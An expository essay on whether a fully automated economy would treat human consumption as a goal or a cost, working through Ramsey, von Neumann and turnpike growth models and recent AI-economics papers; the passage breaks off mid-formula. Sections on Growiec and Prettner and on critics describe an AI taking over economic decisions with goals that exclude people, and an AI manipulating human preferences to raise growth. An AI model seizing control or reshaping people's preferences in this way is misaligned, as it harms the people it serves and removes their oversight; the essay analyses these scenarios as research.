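# Whether a fully automated economy would treat human consumption as a cost to minimise

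## What it means for consumption to be a goal or a cost

In a fully automated economy, machines can do all productive work, including building more machines. No such economy exists, but economists treat it as the limiting case of automation. Human consumption means the goods, services, energy and land that people use for their own lives, whoever pays for them. A fully automated economy might still exist to supply people, and do so far more generously than any economy so far. Or whoever runs it might see food, housing and heating for people as a drain on growth, and spend as little on them as possible.

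The question of whether consumption is a goal or a cost seldom comes up today because most people are workers as well as consumers. A farm worker needs dinner to be able to bring in the harvest, and feeding people is also one of the farm's purposes, so nobody has to decide which reason justifies the dinner. Under full automation, the dinner no longer helps to produce anything, and the former worker eats only if somebody with a claim on the farm's output (possibly the former worker) wants that to happen.

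### Expense and purpose

John Stuart Mill drew this distinction in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He called consumption productive if it maintains people's health, strength and capacity to work, or raises the workers who will succeed them. He called all other consumption unproductive, including gold lace, pineapples and champagne, as well as everything consumed by people who contribute nothing to production. By that definition, all human consumption in a fully automated economy, even of bread, is unproductive. Mill accepted that, on his terms, saving a friend's life is productive labour only if the friend is a worker who produces more than he consumes.

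He also imagined a country in which half of the productive workers supply what production needs and the other half supply everything else. If the second half stopped work for a year, the country would have a miserable year but could then produce as much as before. If the first half stopped, the country would end the year impoverished. In a fully automated economy, everything that machines make for people is like the output of the second half. The machines could stop making it for a year, or for good, without reducing what they could produce afterwards.

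Mill did not think this was a reason to consume less. He considered it a great error to regret the large share of unproductive consumption in a rich country, because it provides for every purpose beyond staying alive. Adam Smith had gone further in *The Wealth of Nations*, calling consumption "the sole end and purpose of all production" and thinking it absurd to try to prove something so evident (reprinted by Liberty Fund in *Adam Smith on consumption as the only end and purpose of production*). He was criticising the mercantilists, who in his view treated production as the end and sacrificed the consumer to the producer.

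James Mill came closer to giving an argument in *Elements of Political Economy*. He argued that no man produces merely for the sake of producing, so production, distribution and exchange are means, and consumption is the end. But this relies on the people who do the producing wanting things. It does not automatically apply to an economy in which machines do the producing, or to an owner who already has everything he can use and would like more machines. In those cases, consumption is the purpose only if it is part of somebody's objective, meaning whatever a planner, owner or machine is trying to maximise. Otherwise it can survive only as an input cost, which producers avoid whenever production can do without it, as it can under full automation.

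### How people get their claim on output

Most people now get their share of output through wages, which economists track with the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to human work. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides economic history by which factor was scarce. Before industrialisation, land was scarce, and population grew until wages fell to subsistence, the least consumption a person can live on. An additional worker was, in purely economic terms, dispensable. Industrialisation made labour the scarce factor, and returns to labour rose to about 20 times subsistence. In Korinek's model of the next stage, output depends on capital and on the sum L + M, where L is human labour and M is machines that replace it one for one. Firms can always build more machines, so labour is no longer the scarce factor.

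*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, shows how the labour share behaves in the simplest version. Output is AK + BL, where K is the stock of machines, L is human labour, and A and B are the productivity of each. If K keeps growing while B and L stay constant, the labour share, BL/(AK + BL), approaches zero, but the wage, B, does not change. A vanishing labour share therefore does not imply falling wages. In other versions of the model, wages rise or fall.

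Even if wages disappear, human consumption need not vanish as a share of total output, because people can live on dividends, rents or public transfers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe two stages in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In the first, labour stops mattering but humans remain the main consumers. In the second, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes other than human consumption. The first stage does not have to lead to the second.

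Workers also save, and their savings help to pay for machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which saving out of the income from physical capital and "artificial labour" (AI that works like a worker but that an owner can buy and multiply like a machine) covers all the investment that further automation requires. In the model, an advance in automation can strengthen breakaway even while it lowers total output at the margin, because it shifts income towards the machines' owners, whose saving pays for the next round. An investor who looks ahead may also start to reduce the programme's reliance on workers' savings while those savings are still useful. The model assumes a fixed saving rate for each kind of income, and breakaway removes only the need for workers' savings. Humans may still own the machines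 and want to consume what the machines make.

### Three things that "cost" can mean

People who call human consumption a cost may mean that it is an expense to firms, that it slows growth, or that it is waste. These are separate claims, and the first is the least worrying once automation is complete. A firm that replaces a worker with a cheaper machine saves a wage. The groceries that the worker used to buy with the wage were never the firm's expense; they were some other firm's revenue. A fully automated firm has no wage bill left to cut. Human consumption touches its accounts as sales, or else through the taxes and dividends that pay for somebody's living. (Whether firms as a group need human customers is a separate question.)

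The same payment can be a cost to one party and the goal of another. In one of Korinek and Lockwood's models, an AI entity owns all the capital, the government taxes the capital income, and people live on the tax revenue alone. Korinek and Lockwood describe the tax as reducing the AI entity's return on its investments. The same tax is all that matters to the planner, who is maximising people's welfare.

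The claim about growth is a claim about opportunity cost, which is what the same resources would have yielded in their best other use. In a fully automated economy the obvious other use is reinvestment: building more machines and other productive capital. Economists call the simplest model of this an AK economy, because output is a constant A times the stock of machines K. A then has a concrete meaning, which Trammell and Korinek give as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If people consume a share c of output, and a fraction d of the machines wears out each year, then

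growth = A(1 − c) − d.

Suppose A is 0.30 and d is 0.05. Growth is then 0.30(1 − c) − 0.05. With output in the starting year set to 1, three consumption shares give the following results after 30 years.

| Consumption share | Growth per year | Output after 30 years | Human consumption after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 808 | 0 |
| 10% | 22% | 390 | 39 |
| 60% | 7% | 7.6 | 4.6 |

The 60% row is close to the present United States, where, as Korinek and Lockwood note, consumption is about two-thirds of income. Consumption clearly slows growth in these examples. But people in the 10% economy end up with more than eight times as much to consume as people in the 60% economy, so a low consumption share does not imply deprivation. On the 22% path, maintaining the consumption that 60% of output provided at the start would take only about 0.15% of output by year 30. Korinek similarly argues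 that a "small sliver" of the rising output could compensate workers for their lost wages, though he expects the politics to be hard.

The 10% economy begins by giving people a sixth of what the 60% economy gives them, which might be below subsistence for some. Its yearly consumption overtakes the 60% economy's only in year 14, and its running total overtakes later still, with the twenty-first annual amount. The best share therefore depends on how much later years count, usually expressed as a discount factor, a number below one that weights next year's benefit relative to this year's. Cutting the share from 10% to zero roughly doubles final output, but people never consume any of it, so they don't benefit however heavily later years are weighted.

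Much of this depends on the AK assumption. A net return of 25% is high but not far from other figures in this literature. Korinek and Lockwood use 20% in a worked example, and one scenario that Korinek reports has steady growth of 18% a year after full automation. The assumption that nothing is in fixed supply is less secure. Trammell and Korinek also consider an economy that needs land, with land earning 5% of income. Long-run growth there is 20 times the rate of technological progress and does not depend on the saving rate. High consumption therefore keeps output permanently below what it could have been but does not slow long-run growth, although with so small a land share the economy could take many decades to approach its long-run growth rate.

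Consumption's share of output can also fall without any growth in return. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) splits output into consumption, replacement of worn-out capital, the costs of automating, and profits that leave the country. As automation in its baseline economy rises from 0 to 0.5 on the model's scale, consumption falls from 1.25 to 0.64, and replacement investment rises from 0.15 to 0.38 because capital wears out faster. Total output falls from 1.40 to 1.10, and consumption's share of it falls from 89% to 58%.

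### When consumption counts as waste

The third claim is often phrased in terms of "deadweight loss", which in economics means only the value lost when a distortion prevents people from doing something worth doing. Suppose a chair costs 8 to make and a buyer would pay up to 10. With a tax of 1, the sale still goes ahead, and the tax just moves 1 from the traders to the government. With a tax of 3, there is no sale and no revenue, and the deadweight loss is the 2 of value that the trade would have created.

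The method of paying for a meal can cause a deadweight loss, but the meal itself is not one if somebody eats and enjoys it, because that person gets the value. According to Korinek and Lockwood, a tax on the ordinary return to capital distorts decisions about how much to invest, while a tax on rents, meaning returns above what was needed to bring the investment about, does not. So feeding a population the same amount of food can cause a large deadweight loss or almost none, depending on what is taxed.

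A person's meal counts as waste only under an objective that gives that person no weight. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the planner instead gives no weight to the AI entity, so whatever the AI entity spends on its own goals counts as lost output. That spending also slows accumulation, just as human consumption does. If the planner gave weight to the AI entity and none to humans, human consumption would be the loss. Efficiency analysis cannot settle which weights are right, because its results depend on weights chosen beforehand.

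### Why ownership and control matter

A market has no objective of its own, so it has no weights. Goods go to whoever is able and willing to pay the most for them. Suppose a family can offer 100 for a plot of land and a data-centre operator offers 150. The operator gets the land, even if nobody wishes the family any harm. If the family owned enough shares in data centres, it might have offered 200 and got the land instead.

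Bidding of this kind would continue after machines made most things cheap. Korinek expects scarcity, which to economists means a price above zero, to be permanent, and suggests that housing, energy and food may become more expensive relative to computers and robots. In *Economics in the Age of AI*, a thought experiment from the Japanese research institute RIETI, Kenta Ikeuchi similarly concludes that land, energy and rare metals would stay limited and that people without wages would need another source of purchasing power. He adds that a guaranteed income would still leave those who control the machines with more power than those who only have access to them.

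Korinek and Lockwood give three readings of the AI entity that owns everything in their model. It could stand for a few very rich people who have nearly all the consumption they want and reinvest the rest, or for AI systems that accumulate resources as a means to their own ends. It could also be an AI system that a government or non-profit runs for human benefit, in which case it should spend nothing on itself and all of its output should go either to people or to reinvestment on their behalf. The production technology is the same in all three, and what people receive depends on who owns the machines and who decides what they are for.

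But even a well-meaning owner may be outgrown by competitors who spend less on human consumption. If two owners in the AK economy above start with equal stocks of machines, and one spends 10% of output on human consumption while the other spends 60%, the first will own about 98% of the machines after 30 years, unless taxes, law or a shortage of land prevents it.

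## Growth models in which human consumption is the goal

Most economists who model full automation assume that somebody runs the economy for the sake of human consumption. This is usually a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who divides each year's output between consumption and new machines, or a household that makes the same choice about its own income. Machines are worth building in these models only because they let people consume more later. Even a planner who cares only about people, however, may give them a very small share of output for a long time.

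### The Ramsey rule

The set-up goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who asked in 1928 how much of its income a nation should save. David Cass and Tjalling Koopmans gave it its modern form in 1965. The planner adds up the utility that people get from consumption in every year, giving later years less weight, and picks the path with the largest total. Three numbers determine that path:

- r is the net return on machines: what a unit of output invested in them yields in a year, after wear.
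- ρ (rho) is the discount rate, which measures impatience. A ρ of 0.04 corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.96.
- θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. To somebody who consumes C, one more unit is worth C^−θ. If consumption doubles, an extra unit is worth half as much as before with θ = 1, and a quarter as much with θ = 2.

Suppose the planner takes one unit of goods away from people this year and builds machines with it. This loses C₀^−θ of utility, where C₀ is this year's consumption. By next year the unit has become 1 + r units, each worth C₁^−θ, and the planner divides the gain by 1 + ρ because it comes a year late. On the best path the loss and the gain are equal, since otherwise the planner could do better by moving some consumption from one year to the other. So

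(C₁/C₀)^θ = (1 + r)/(1 + ρ).

For small rates this is very nearly the growth rule

g = (r − ρ)/θ,

where g is the yearly growth of consumption. (The rule is exact if time runs continuously instead of in yearly steps.) A high θ slows growth because there is little point in making rich descendants richer still.

In the AK economy with A = 0.30 and depreciation of 0.05, r is 0.25. With ρ = 0.04, the rule gives g = 0.21/θ. Consumption and output grow at the same rate on this path, so by the AK growth formula, consumption's share of output is 1 − (g + 0.05)/0.30. The last column below sets output in the starting year to 1 and compounds growth yearly.

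| θ | Growth per year | Consumption share | Human consumption after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 13% | 41 |
| 1.5 | 14% | 37% | 19 |
| 2 | 10.5% | 48% | 9.7 |
| 4 | 5.3% | 66% | 3.1 |

The planner with θ = 1 reinvests 87% of output, solely for people's benefit. Human consumption starts at little more than a quarter of what it would be under the planner with θ = 2, but overtakes it in the fifteenth year and is about four times as high by the thirtieth. Someone who saw only the first year's accounts would find it hard to distinguish this planner from one who regarded people as a drain on growth. The share of income consumed reaches the current American level of two-thirds only with θ = 4.

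A lot therefore depends on θ, and the evidence on it is only moderately helpful. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use values from 0.7 to 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates, and they prefer values above 1. But those estimates come from economies that grow by a few per cent a year, and nobody has observed how people trade off the present against the future when output grows by 20%.

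At the bottom of that range, where θ = 0.7, the rule requires consumption to grow by 30% a year, but the economy could grow by only 25% even if people consumed nothing. The planner could improve any plan by postponing more consumption, so there is no best path. Economists rule this out by requiring ρ to be greater than (1 − θ)r. They impose this requirement to make the problem solvable, not because of evidence about what people want.

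### How long a low share would last

The 13% share applies when machines never get better at making machines. With θ = 1, the planner spends the equivalent of 4% of the machine stock on people each year, whatever the machines yield, so the consumption share is ρ/A. If A doubles to 0.60, the share halves to under 7%. If A keeps rising, the share tends to zero, while people's actual consumption grows faster and faster. With θ = 2, the share would stay close to one half. The consumption share can therefore approach zero even in an economy that exists only to supply people.

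The rule also makes no allowance for subsistence. Suppose people need 30% of the starting year's output to stay alive, and only consumption above that amount counts towards utility. A planner with θ = 1 must then set aside enough machines to produce that amount for ever, and applies the rule to the rest. The consumption share begins at about 39%, drops below 20% within ten years, and then approaches 13%. The subsistence floor protects people in the early years, when the rule alone might leave them too little to live on, but makes hardly any difference later.

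Scarce land has the opposite effect, but only after a very long time. If land earns 5% of income and technology doesn't improve, extra machines yield less and less, and growth eventually stops. The planner then reinvests only enough to replace worn-out machines, which leaves about 47% of output for people at any value of θ. Starting from A = 0.30, however, the stock of machines would first have to grow about ten-billion-fold.

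Fast growth does not necessarily require a low consumption share. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a fixed saving rate, so nobody in their model chooses how much to consume. They estimate that the computing hardware for one AI worker costs about $15,000, based on a rough figure for the computation a human brain performs. At that price, output can grow by more than 30% a year if the economy saves about 20% of it, which leaves 80% for people to consume. A $15,000 machine that does the work of an average American produces enough to cover its replacement very quickly, which in AK terms means a value of A far above 0.30. The brain figure could be badly wrong, and a more expensive AI worker would require more saving. Erdil and Besiroglu also note that automation could raise saving by shifting wealth to people who save a lot, or lower it if households save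 less because they expect to be richer.

### How recent models account for people

The research institute Epoch AI built a Ramsey planner into *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI development and its effects on the economy. Each year, the planner chooses how much output people consume and how much to invest in computing power, in research on hardware and software, and in other capital, to maximise the discounted value of a representative household's consumption. Unlike in the AK economy, building capacity quickly costs extra, and users can add a resource in fixed supply. Users can also make the planner uncertain about whether AI will pay off, or make it ignore some of the benefits of research. Either change would reduce investment in AI and leave more output for other uses, including consumption.

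*GATE* models an economy without owners, because Epoch AI solved the planner's problem to avoid arbitrary choices about how AI markets work. This simplification is reasonable for estimating how fast output could grow, but it matters more when asking who gets to consume. In one of the model's two labour-market settings, workers whose tasks machines take over leave the workforce permanently. They still consume, because the model has a single household that receives everything people consume. In a real economy, those workers would need dividends, transfers or support from relatives.

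*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) replaces the planner with a household that owns wealth, earns the going return on it and follows the same kind of saving rule. The economy accumulates data as well as machines, which widens the range of tasks that machines can do. The model then has a best path on which automation becomes complete within a finite time and consumption grows without limit. The household receives this consumption because it owned the wealth from the start.

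*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power. Once they do everything that growth depends on, a worker is worth the computing power their work saves, and wages settle at or below the cost of running a replacement. Because computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income tends to zero, as in Trammell and Korinek's simplest model.

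By Restrepo's own figures, the fall need not come soon. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains have about 80,000 times the present capacity of all computers. For the very long run, he cites an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for computers, which would make human work negligible by comparison. The comparison depends on software using computing power about as well as a brain does.

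Restrepo also argues that total wages would end up no lower than before. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. If they could earn more that way, in a competitive economy they would already be doing it. This argument holds only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs, because otherwise the workers would have to outbid firms that use AI for land and energy. Restrepo answers that wages and land rents together would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole owns them by assumption, but a tenant who owns no land would earn a lower wage and pay a higher rent.

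Most income in Restrepo's economy goes to whoever owns the computing power, and he leaves open who that is. He suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. In the main model, computing power grows on its own, so growth would be the same whether the owners spent all their income on people or none of it. This result depends on the model leaving out saving decisions, through which human consumption could otherwise slow growth.

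In Restrepo's extension to science, society faces something closer to a saving decision, because it divides computing power between producing goods now and research that raises output later. Suppose computing power grows by 20% a year, ρ is 0.04, and his parameter for how fast ideas get harder to find is 3. Under his formula, society devotes 22% of computing power to science if θ = 1 and 12% if θ = 2. As in the AK economy, a society that benefits less from being very rich keeps more for the present.

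One of Restrepo's examples shows how easily a description of the technology can assume the goal. He lists "feeding and sheltering people" among possible kinds of bottleneck work, meaning work without which output cannot keep growing. After full automation, this is true only if the measured output is something people value. Restrepo acknowledges that which work counts as a bottleneck depends on future preferences.

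In their 2026 review in the *Annual Review of Economics*, Trammell and Korinek use an individual investor's saving rule to show that if machines keep improving at a constant rate, the investor's consumption grows at an ever-increasing rate, unless θ rises fast enough as people get richer. Saving may rise or fall in the meantime. They cite Berg and colleagues, who stress that people living off capital save more than people living off wages. They also cite models in which impatient retirees hold most of the capital. Identical machines can therefore produce different consumption shares depending on who owns them, though all the owners are human in the versions they review.

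| Model | Whose utility counts | Who owns the capital | Consumption share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | One representative household's | Left out; a planner allocates everything | The planner chooses it each year |
| *Data-Driven Automation* | A household's | The household | The household chooses it |
| Restrepo | Nobody's in the main model; society's in the science extension | Unspecified owners of computing power | Not determined; labour share tends to zero |
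| Trammell and Korinek | An investor's | Human savers, who differ between models | Not reported; the saving rate may rise or fall |
| Growiec and Prettner | Humanity's, if the AI's goals match people's | An AI controls it after taking over | Assumed path of consumption, or zero |

### The same mathematics with another goal

The last row differs from the others because Growiec and Prettner change the objective but keep the economy the same. In their model, an AI takes over all important decisions. If its goals match people's, it solves exactly Ramsey's problem, which is to maximise the discounted utility of human consumption when whatever people do not consume becomes new capital. If its goal is instead some other good, with paperclips as the standard example, that good replaces human consumption in the same problem, and people get nothing and die.

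The growth rule does not change either. If the paperclip planner in the AK economy has θ = 1 and ρ = 0.04, the economy still grows by 21% a year. The planner spends 13% of output on the final goal and reinvests 87%, just like the planner who cares only about people. Total output, investment and interest rates are identical in the two economies. The theory of saving describes how to pursue a goal over time, and it applies to any goal with the right mathematical form.

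A second failure is closer to treating people as a cost to minimise. Growiec and Prettner suppose that human consumption has two parts and that the AI's objective includes only one. The omitted part might be fresh water, or air at a temperature people can survive. Supplying it uses up resources and adds nothing to the objective, so the AI cuts it to the minimum, typically zero. If the AI cannot yet supply one part without the other, people survive, and their consumption might look secure, until somebody invents a way to separate the two.

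Even an AI that aims at human welfare needs some rule for combining different people's welfare. An AI that maximises total utility might prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. One that maximises average utility might keep the population small, by birth control or by killing. One that maximises the welfare of the worst-off person would redistribute until everybody had the same. Growiec and Prettner conclude that many people could fare badly even under an AI whose goals are right in principle. The consumption share doesn't show these differences, since the same 48% of output can be shared among everybody or go to a few people.

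The paper's numerical results show how large a chance of immediate extinction a planner would accept in return for growth in consumption. Growiec and Prettner let consumption start at its present level and grow at rates between 5% and 40%, without working out what share of output that takes. With ρ = 0.03 and growth of 30%, the planner would accept a chance of about 45% if θ = 1, 0.28% if θ = 1.5, and roughly 0.001% if θ = 2. (The text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but the paper's table implies 0.28%.) When θ is above 1, utility has an upper limit however much people consume, so extra growth cannot make up for the risk of losing everything. The planner who gives people the least consumption in the early years would therefore also accept the highest risk of extinction.

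These models don't show how likely it is that an AI, or a human owner, would leave people out of the objective. Human consumption is zero in Growiec and Prettner's model because of the objective they chose, and it is positive in *GATE* for the same reason. The models cannot show that human consumption would remain the goal of a fully automated economy, because each one assumes from the start either that it is the goal or that it isn't.

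### Whether the assumptions carry over

Critics object that economists who write about advanced AI change the numbers in their models but not the structure. They still assume that only humans consume, that humans own the capital, that courts protect their property, and that their preferences don't change. These assumptions describe the present economy quite well, so papers seldom state them. But AI systems could have goals of their own and spend resources on them, and that spending should arguably count as consumption too. Property rights are often just database records, and they hold only as long as a state is willing and able to enforce them. An AI system much more capable than humans might also change people's preferences about as easily as parents change a five-year-old's.

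The point about preferences weakens the Ramsey rule more than it may seem to, because the planner takes ρ and θ as given. Suppose an AI system that benefits from faster growth persuades people that they would gladly wait to consume, and θ falls from 2 to 1. The recommended consumption share drops from 48% to 13%, though the planner is still maximising people's utility as they now see it. The model has no way to distinguish whether people became more patient on their own or were persuaded to.

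Earlier technologies also prompted predictions of a transformed society, which is a fair reason to be sceptical about claims that everything will change. People got nearly all human knowledge on their phones and went on owning firms and buying groceries much as before. But this defence of the models is weaker for full automation, because search engines and tractors never took over decisions about what to produce and for whom. A technology that could run firms and hold assets would call into question assumptions that earlier ones did not.

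Economists can also reply that some of their main results do not depend on who consumes, but I think this is true of only some of the literature's claims.

The growth rate of an AK economy depends on how much of its output goes into new machines, and the labour share depends on how many machines there are. Neither changes if some of the consumers are AI systems, so the objection doesn't affect forecasts of growth or the labour share, but it does affect forecasts of human consumption. Suppose people own a tenth of the machines and AI systems own the rest, and all of them save according to the rule with θ = 1 and ρ = 0.04. The economy still grows by 21% a year and still consumes 13% of its output, but people consume only 1.3% of output.

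Another reply is that every model leaves things out, and that a narrow model is useful if its author says what it leaves out. The critics accept this, but object when narrow results circulate as general forecasts. To show how quickly such forecasts weaken, they imagine an analysis that rests on ten unexamined assumptions. If each is 60% likely to hold, the chance that all ten hold is only 0.6%. The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the assumptions as independent, and the example supposes that any one failure would overturn the result. In practice, a state that reliably enforces property rights probably also makes humans likelier to keep their capital. The labour share result needs far fewer than ten assumptions, though a forecast that people will be well supplied needs more than the labour share result does, including some about politics.

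Some economists who work on these questions agree with the critics and blame academic publishing, where reviewers accept a small change to an established model more readily than an unfamiliar model. That may explain the habit, but it doesn't justify the assumptions, and some papers depart from them. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls existing growth models indispensable, but argues that an objective made up only of consumption, total utility or survival leaves much of a good life unspecified. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) mostly assumes that human-owned companies administer the income from AI services, but in its final scenario the AI keeps that income itself. Growth still accelerates in that scenario, but the human economy's share of the total gradually vanishes and the AI captures the gains.

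## Growth models in which human consumption is an input

Models in an older tradition of economics treat workers' food as an input that production uses up, like seed or coal. They therefore show directly what could happen to that food once production no longer needs workers.

### Wages as the upkeep of workers

The classical economists, from William Petty in the seventeenth century to David Ricardo in the early nineteenth, defined an economy's surplus as the year's output minus the materials and tools used up in production and the necessities that kept the workers alive. This surplus went to capitalists and landlords. Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, point out that wages were therefore as indispensable an input as raw materials or machines. James Mill thought consumption was the end of all production, but in the same book he also listed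 the labourer's food among the agents of production.

The number of workers was itself a result of growth. In the simplest version, population adjusted to however many workers employers wanted at a given real wage, so a shortage of labour could never limit growth. Ricardo thought a shortage of fertile land could, because feeding more workers meant farming worse land, which made food more expensive, pushed up wages and reduced profits. He told Malthus in 1814 that if Britain could add a piece of fertile land every time it added to its capital, profits would never fall. This limit comes from the need to feed workers, so a fully automated economy wouldn't face it, though its machines might also need the land.

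### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann gave this view a general form in a paper that came out in German in 1937. Von Neumann (1945), in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, the English version, describes an economy as a list of processes, each of which turns one bundle of goods into another in a year. Process i uses up an amount aᵢⱼ of good j and produces an amount bᵢⱼ. Von Neumann looks for a path on which every process grows by the same factor α each year, with prices yⱼ and an interest factor β (one plus the interest rate). If xᵢ is the scale of process i, the path has to meet two conditions:

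- For every good, α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ. This year's output must cover next year's inputs, and any good left over has a price of zero.
- For every process, Σⱼ bᵢⱼyⱼ ≤ β Σⱼ aᵢⱼyⱼ. No process earns more than the going rate of interest, and nobody runs a process that earns less.

He proved that such a path exists, that α and β are equal on it, and that α is the fastest balanced growth the technology allows. The economy reaches this maximum through ordinary prices, without a planner.

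In von Neumann's growth model, human consumption appears only as an input, through the necessities of life that workers consume. He assumed that "all income in excess of necessities of life will be reinvested" and that labour and land could expand without limit. *Introducing Formalism in Economics* describes the workers in his model as draft animals who save nothing. The owners consume nothing, and Kurz and Salvadori repeat Lancaster's description of them as "mere investing machines". Von Neumann made these assumptions to isolate how goods produce other goods, not to recommend an economic policy.

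Suppose one machine yields 1.3 units of output a year, including whatever remains of the machine, and each unit can serve as either a machine or food. If the machine needs attendants who eat 0.1 units a year, the process uses up 1.1 units to yield 1.3, so the growth factor is 1.3/1.1, or about 1.18. If the machine needs no attendants, it is 1.3.

Interest then rises to 30%, so under von Neumann's price condition the 1.1 units tied up in an attended machine must return 1.43. They return only 1.3, so owners stop using attendants.

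The attendants' food no longer contributes to next year's output. How much this matters depends on whether the amount they eat grows with the economy. The table starts from a stock of 1.1 units and covers 30 years.

| What people eat each year | Growth per year | Stock after 30 years | Food in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every machine | 18% | 165 | 15 |
| 0.1 in total | 18% at first, then approaching 30% | 1,747 | 0.1 |
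| Nothing | 30% | 2,882 | 0 |

A planner who wanted the largest stock in year 30 would choose the last row, because the 0.1 used for food in the first year alone could have grown into 262 units of machines. Feeding the original attendants forever reduces the final stock by 39%, even though their food soon becomes a negligible share of output. Long-run growth still approaches 30%, so a planner who cared only about that rate could keep a fixed population alive without lowering it.

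Von Neumann also required every process to use or produce at least a little of every good. Without this condition, he warned, the economy might break up into disconnected parts and have no single growth factor. Full automation makes such a break conceivable. A machine sector that neither uses nor produces food could grow by 30% a year while a farming sector that feeds people doesn't grow at all.

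### The turnpike theorem

Von Neumann's economy is already on its fastest path, whereas a real one would start with the wrong mix of goods, and the mix wanted at the end might be different again. Paul Samuelson, Robert Dorfman and Robert Solow explained in 1958 why a real economy should use the fastest path anyway, and Trélat and Zuazua (2025) retell their driving analogy in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*. Minor roads are best for a short trip, but on a long one a driver saves time by going out of the way to the motorway (a turnpike, in American usage), staying on it for most of the distance and leaving near the destination.

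In *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal* (1961), Radner turned this into a theorem about a planner who judges a path only by the final stock. Under certain conditions, each of this planner's best paths stays close to von Neumann's fastest path in all but a limited number of periods, and that limit doesn't depend on the length of the plan. If the limit is six years, a 20-year plan spends at least 14 years near the fastest path, and a 100-year plan spends at least 94.

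Trélat and Zuazua prove a sharper version for a simpler class of problems, in which the system is linear and the planner pays a quadratic penalty for missing a target. At time t in a plan of length T, the distance from the steady state is at most a constant times

e^(−νt) + e^(−ν(T−t)),

where ν measures how quickly the system can adjust. With ν = 0.2 and a plan of 100 years, this expression is about 1 at either end and 0.00009 in year 50. With a plan of 10 years it is still 0.74 in the middle, so the theorem has little to offer a planner in a hurry.

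The turnpike, the path of fastest balanced growth, includes steady food production only while machines need human attendants. After automation, Radner's planner would produce food only if the target included it, and even then only near the end. A planner whose target was the largest possible stock of grain in year 30 would build only machines until almost the last year, and people would starve before the grain was grown.

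A planner who values consumption in every year has a different turnpike. *Optimum Growth in an Aggregative Model of Capital Accumulation* (Cass, 1966) shows that the paths with the greatest welfare from consumption stay near the modified golden rule, where people continue to consume. In its simplest form, with a constant population and technology, the rule is to add machines until the return on one more has fallen to the planner's rate of impatience.

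Under a Ramsey planner with θ = 2, the AK economy grows by 10.5% a year forever, though it could grow by 25% if people consumed nothing. Whether the planner cares about people therefore matters in the long run. This is a counterexample to the claim in *Typical properties of optimal growth in the Von Neumann expanding model* that the two routes generally coincide after an initial stretch.

### Firms that keep everything

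Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, reaches a similar place without a planner, and without using von Neumann's model. His thought experiment puts highly advanced AI in charge of firms, in a society whose government does little except support markets. Firms grow mainly out of retained earnings, the income they don't pay out. For all firms together, these are

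RE = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g,

where F is output, w is wages, L is labour, K is capital, i is the dividends and interest that households receive on it, δ is wear and g is taxes. Suppose output is 100, and firms pay 55 in wages, 10 in dividends and interest, 15 to replace worn-out capital and 10 in taxes. They retain 10. If they stopped paying wages they would retain 65, and if they stopped paying dividends and interest too, 75.

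Pueyo expects firms that retain more to outgrow the others. If human labour stays competitive, wages fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work, as in von Neumann's model. He takes this possibility seriously because machines depend on scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements that are easy to recycle. If human labour isn't competitive, wages (w) fall to zero for every kind of worker. Payments to owners (i) also fall to zero, because a firm that has no owners, or is owned by other firms, can keep what its rivals pay to households.

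The conclusion about wages requires few assumptions beyond full automation. The conclusion about owners is weaker, because shareholders can replace managers who never pay anything out. Pueyo argues that firms will get better at influencing people's wants, including those of owners, and that software already handled between half and two-thirds of American share trading when he was writing. But that software traded on behalf of people who still owned the shares. He also assumes that politics will not limit markets, and he is unsure whether maximising each firm's growth would maximise the economy's growth.

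### People and machines on the same terms

Von Neumann treated workers as one more good. Korinek does nearly the reverse and treats machines as one more population. In standard models, people absorb consumption, supply labour and follow their preferences, while machines absorb investment, supply capital services and do what the technology dictates. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, describes both in the same way:

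- Each absorbs resources that maintain it, improve it or add to its numbers.
- Each supplies something that production can use.
- An economist can describe the behaviour of either as maximising utility or as maximising growth, and the mathematics is the same.
- Each multiplies at a rate that depends on what it absorbs. If there are N of them and each absorbs x, next period's number is G(x)·N.

"Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, and he considers the two to have the same economic function. The machines need not be conscious or want anything.

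Subsistence, s, is the amount at which G(s) = 1, so that numbers stay constant. For people, Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, offers several versions of G. In the Malthusian one, population grows by a normal rate n if people get at least s, and by proportionately less if they don't:

next period's population = min(1, x/s) × (1 + n) × N.

If n is 1% and people get 90% of subsistence, the population falls by about 9% in one period. Korinek considers this version relevant to poor countries and also gives versions in which population doesn't depend on income.

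The conflict comes from a factor in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In his simplest economy, output is

Y = T^α (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α),

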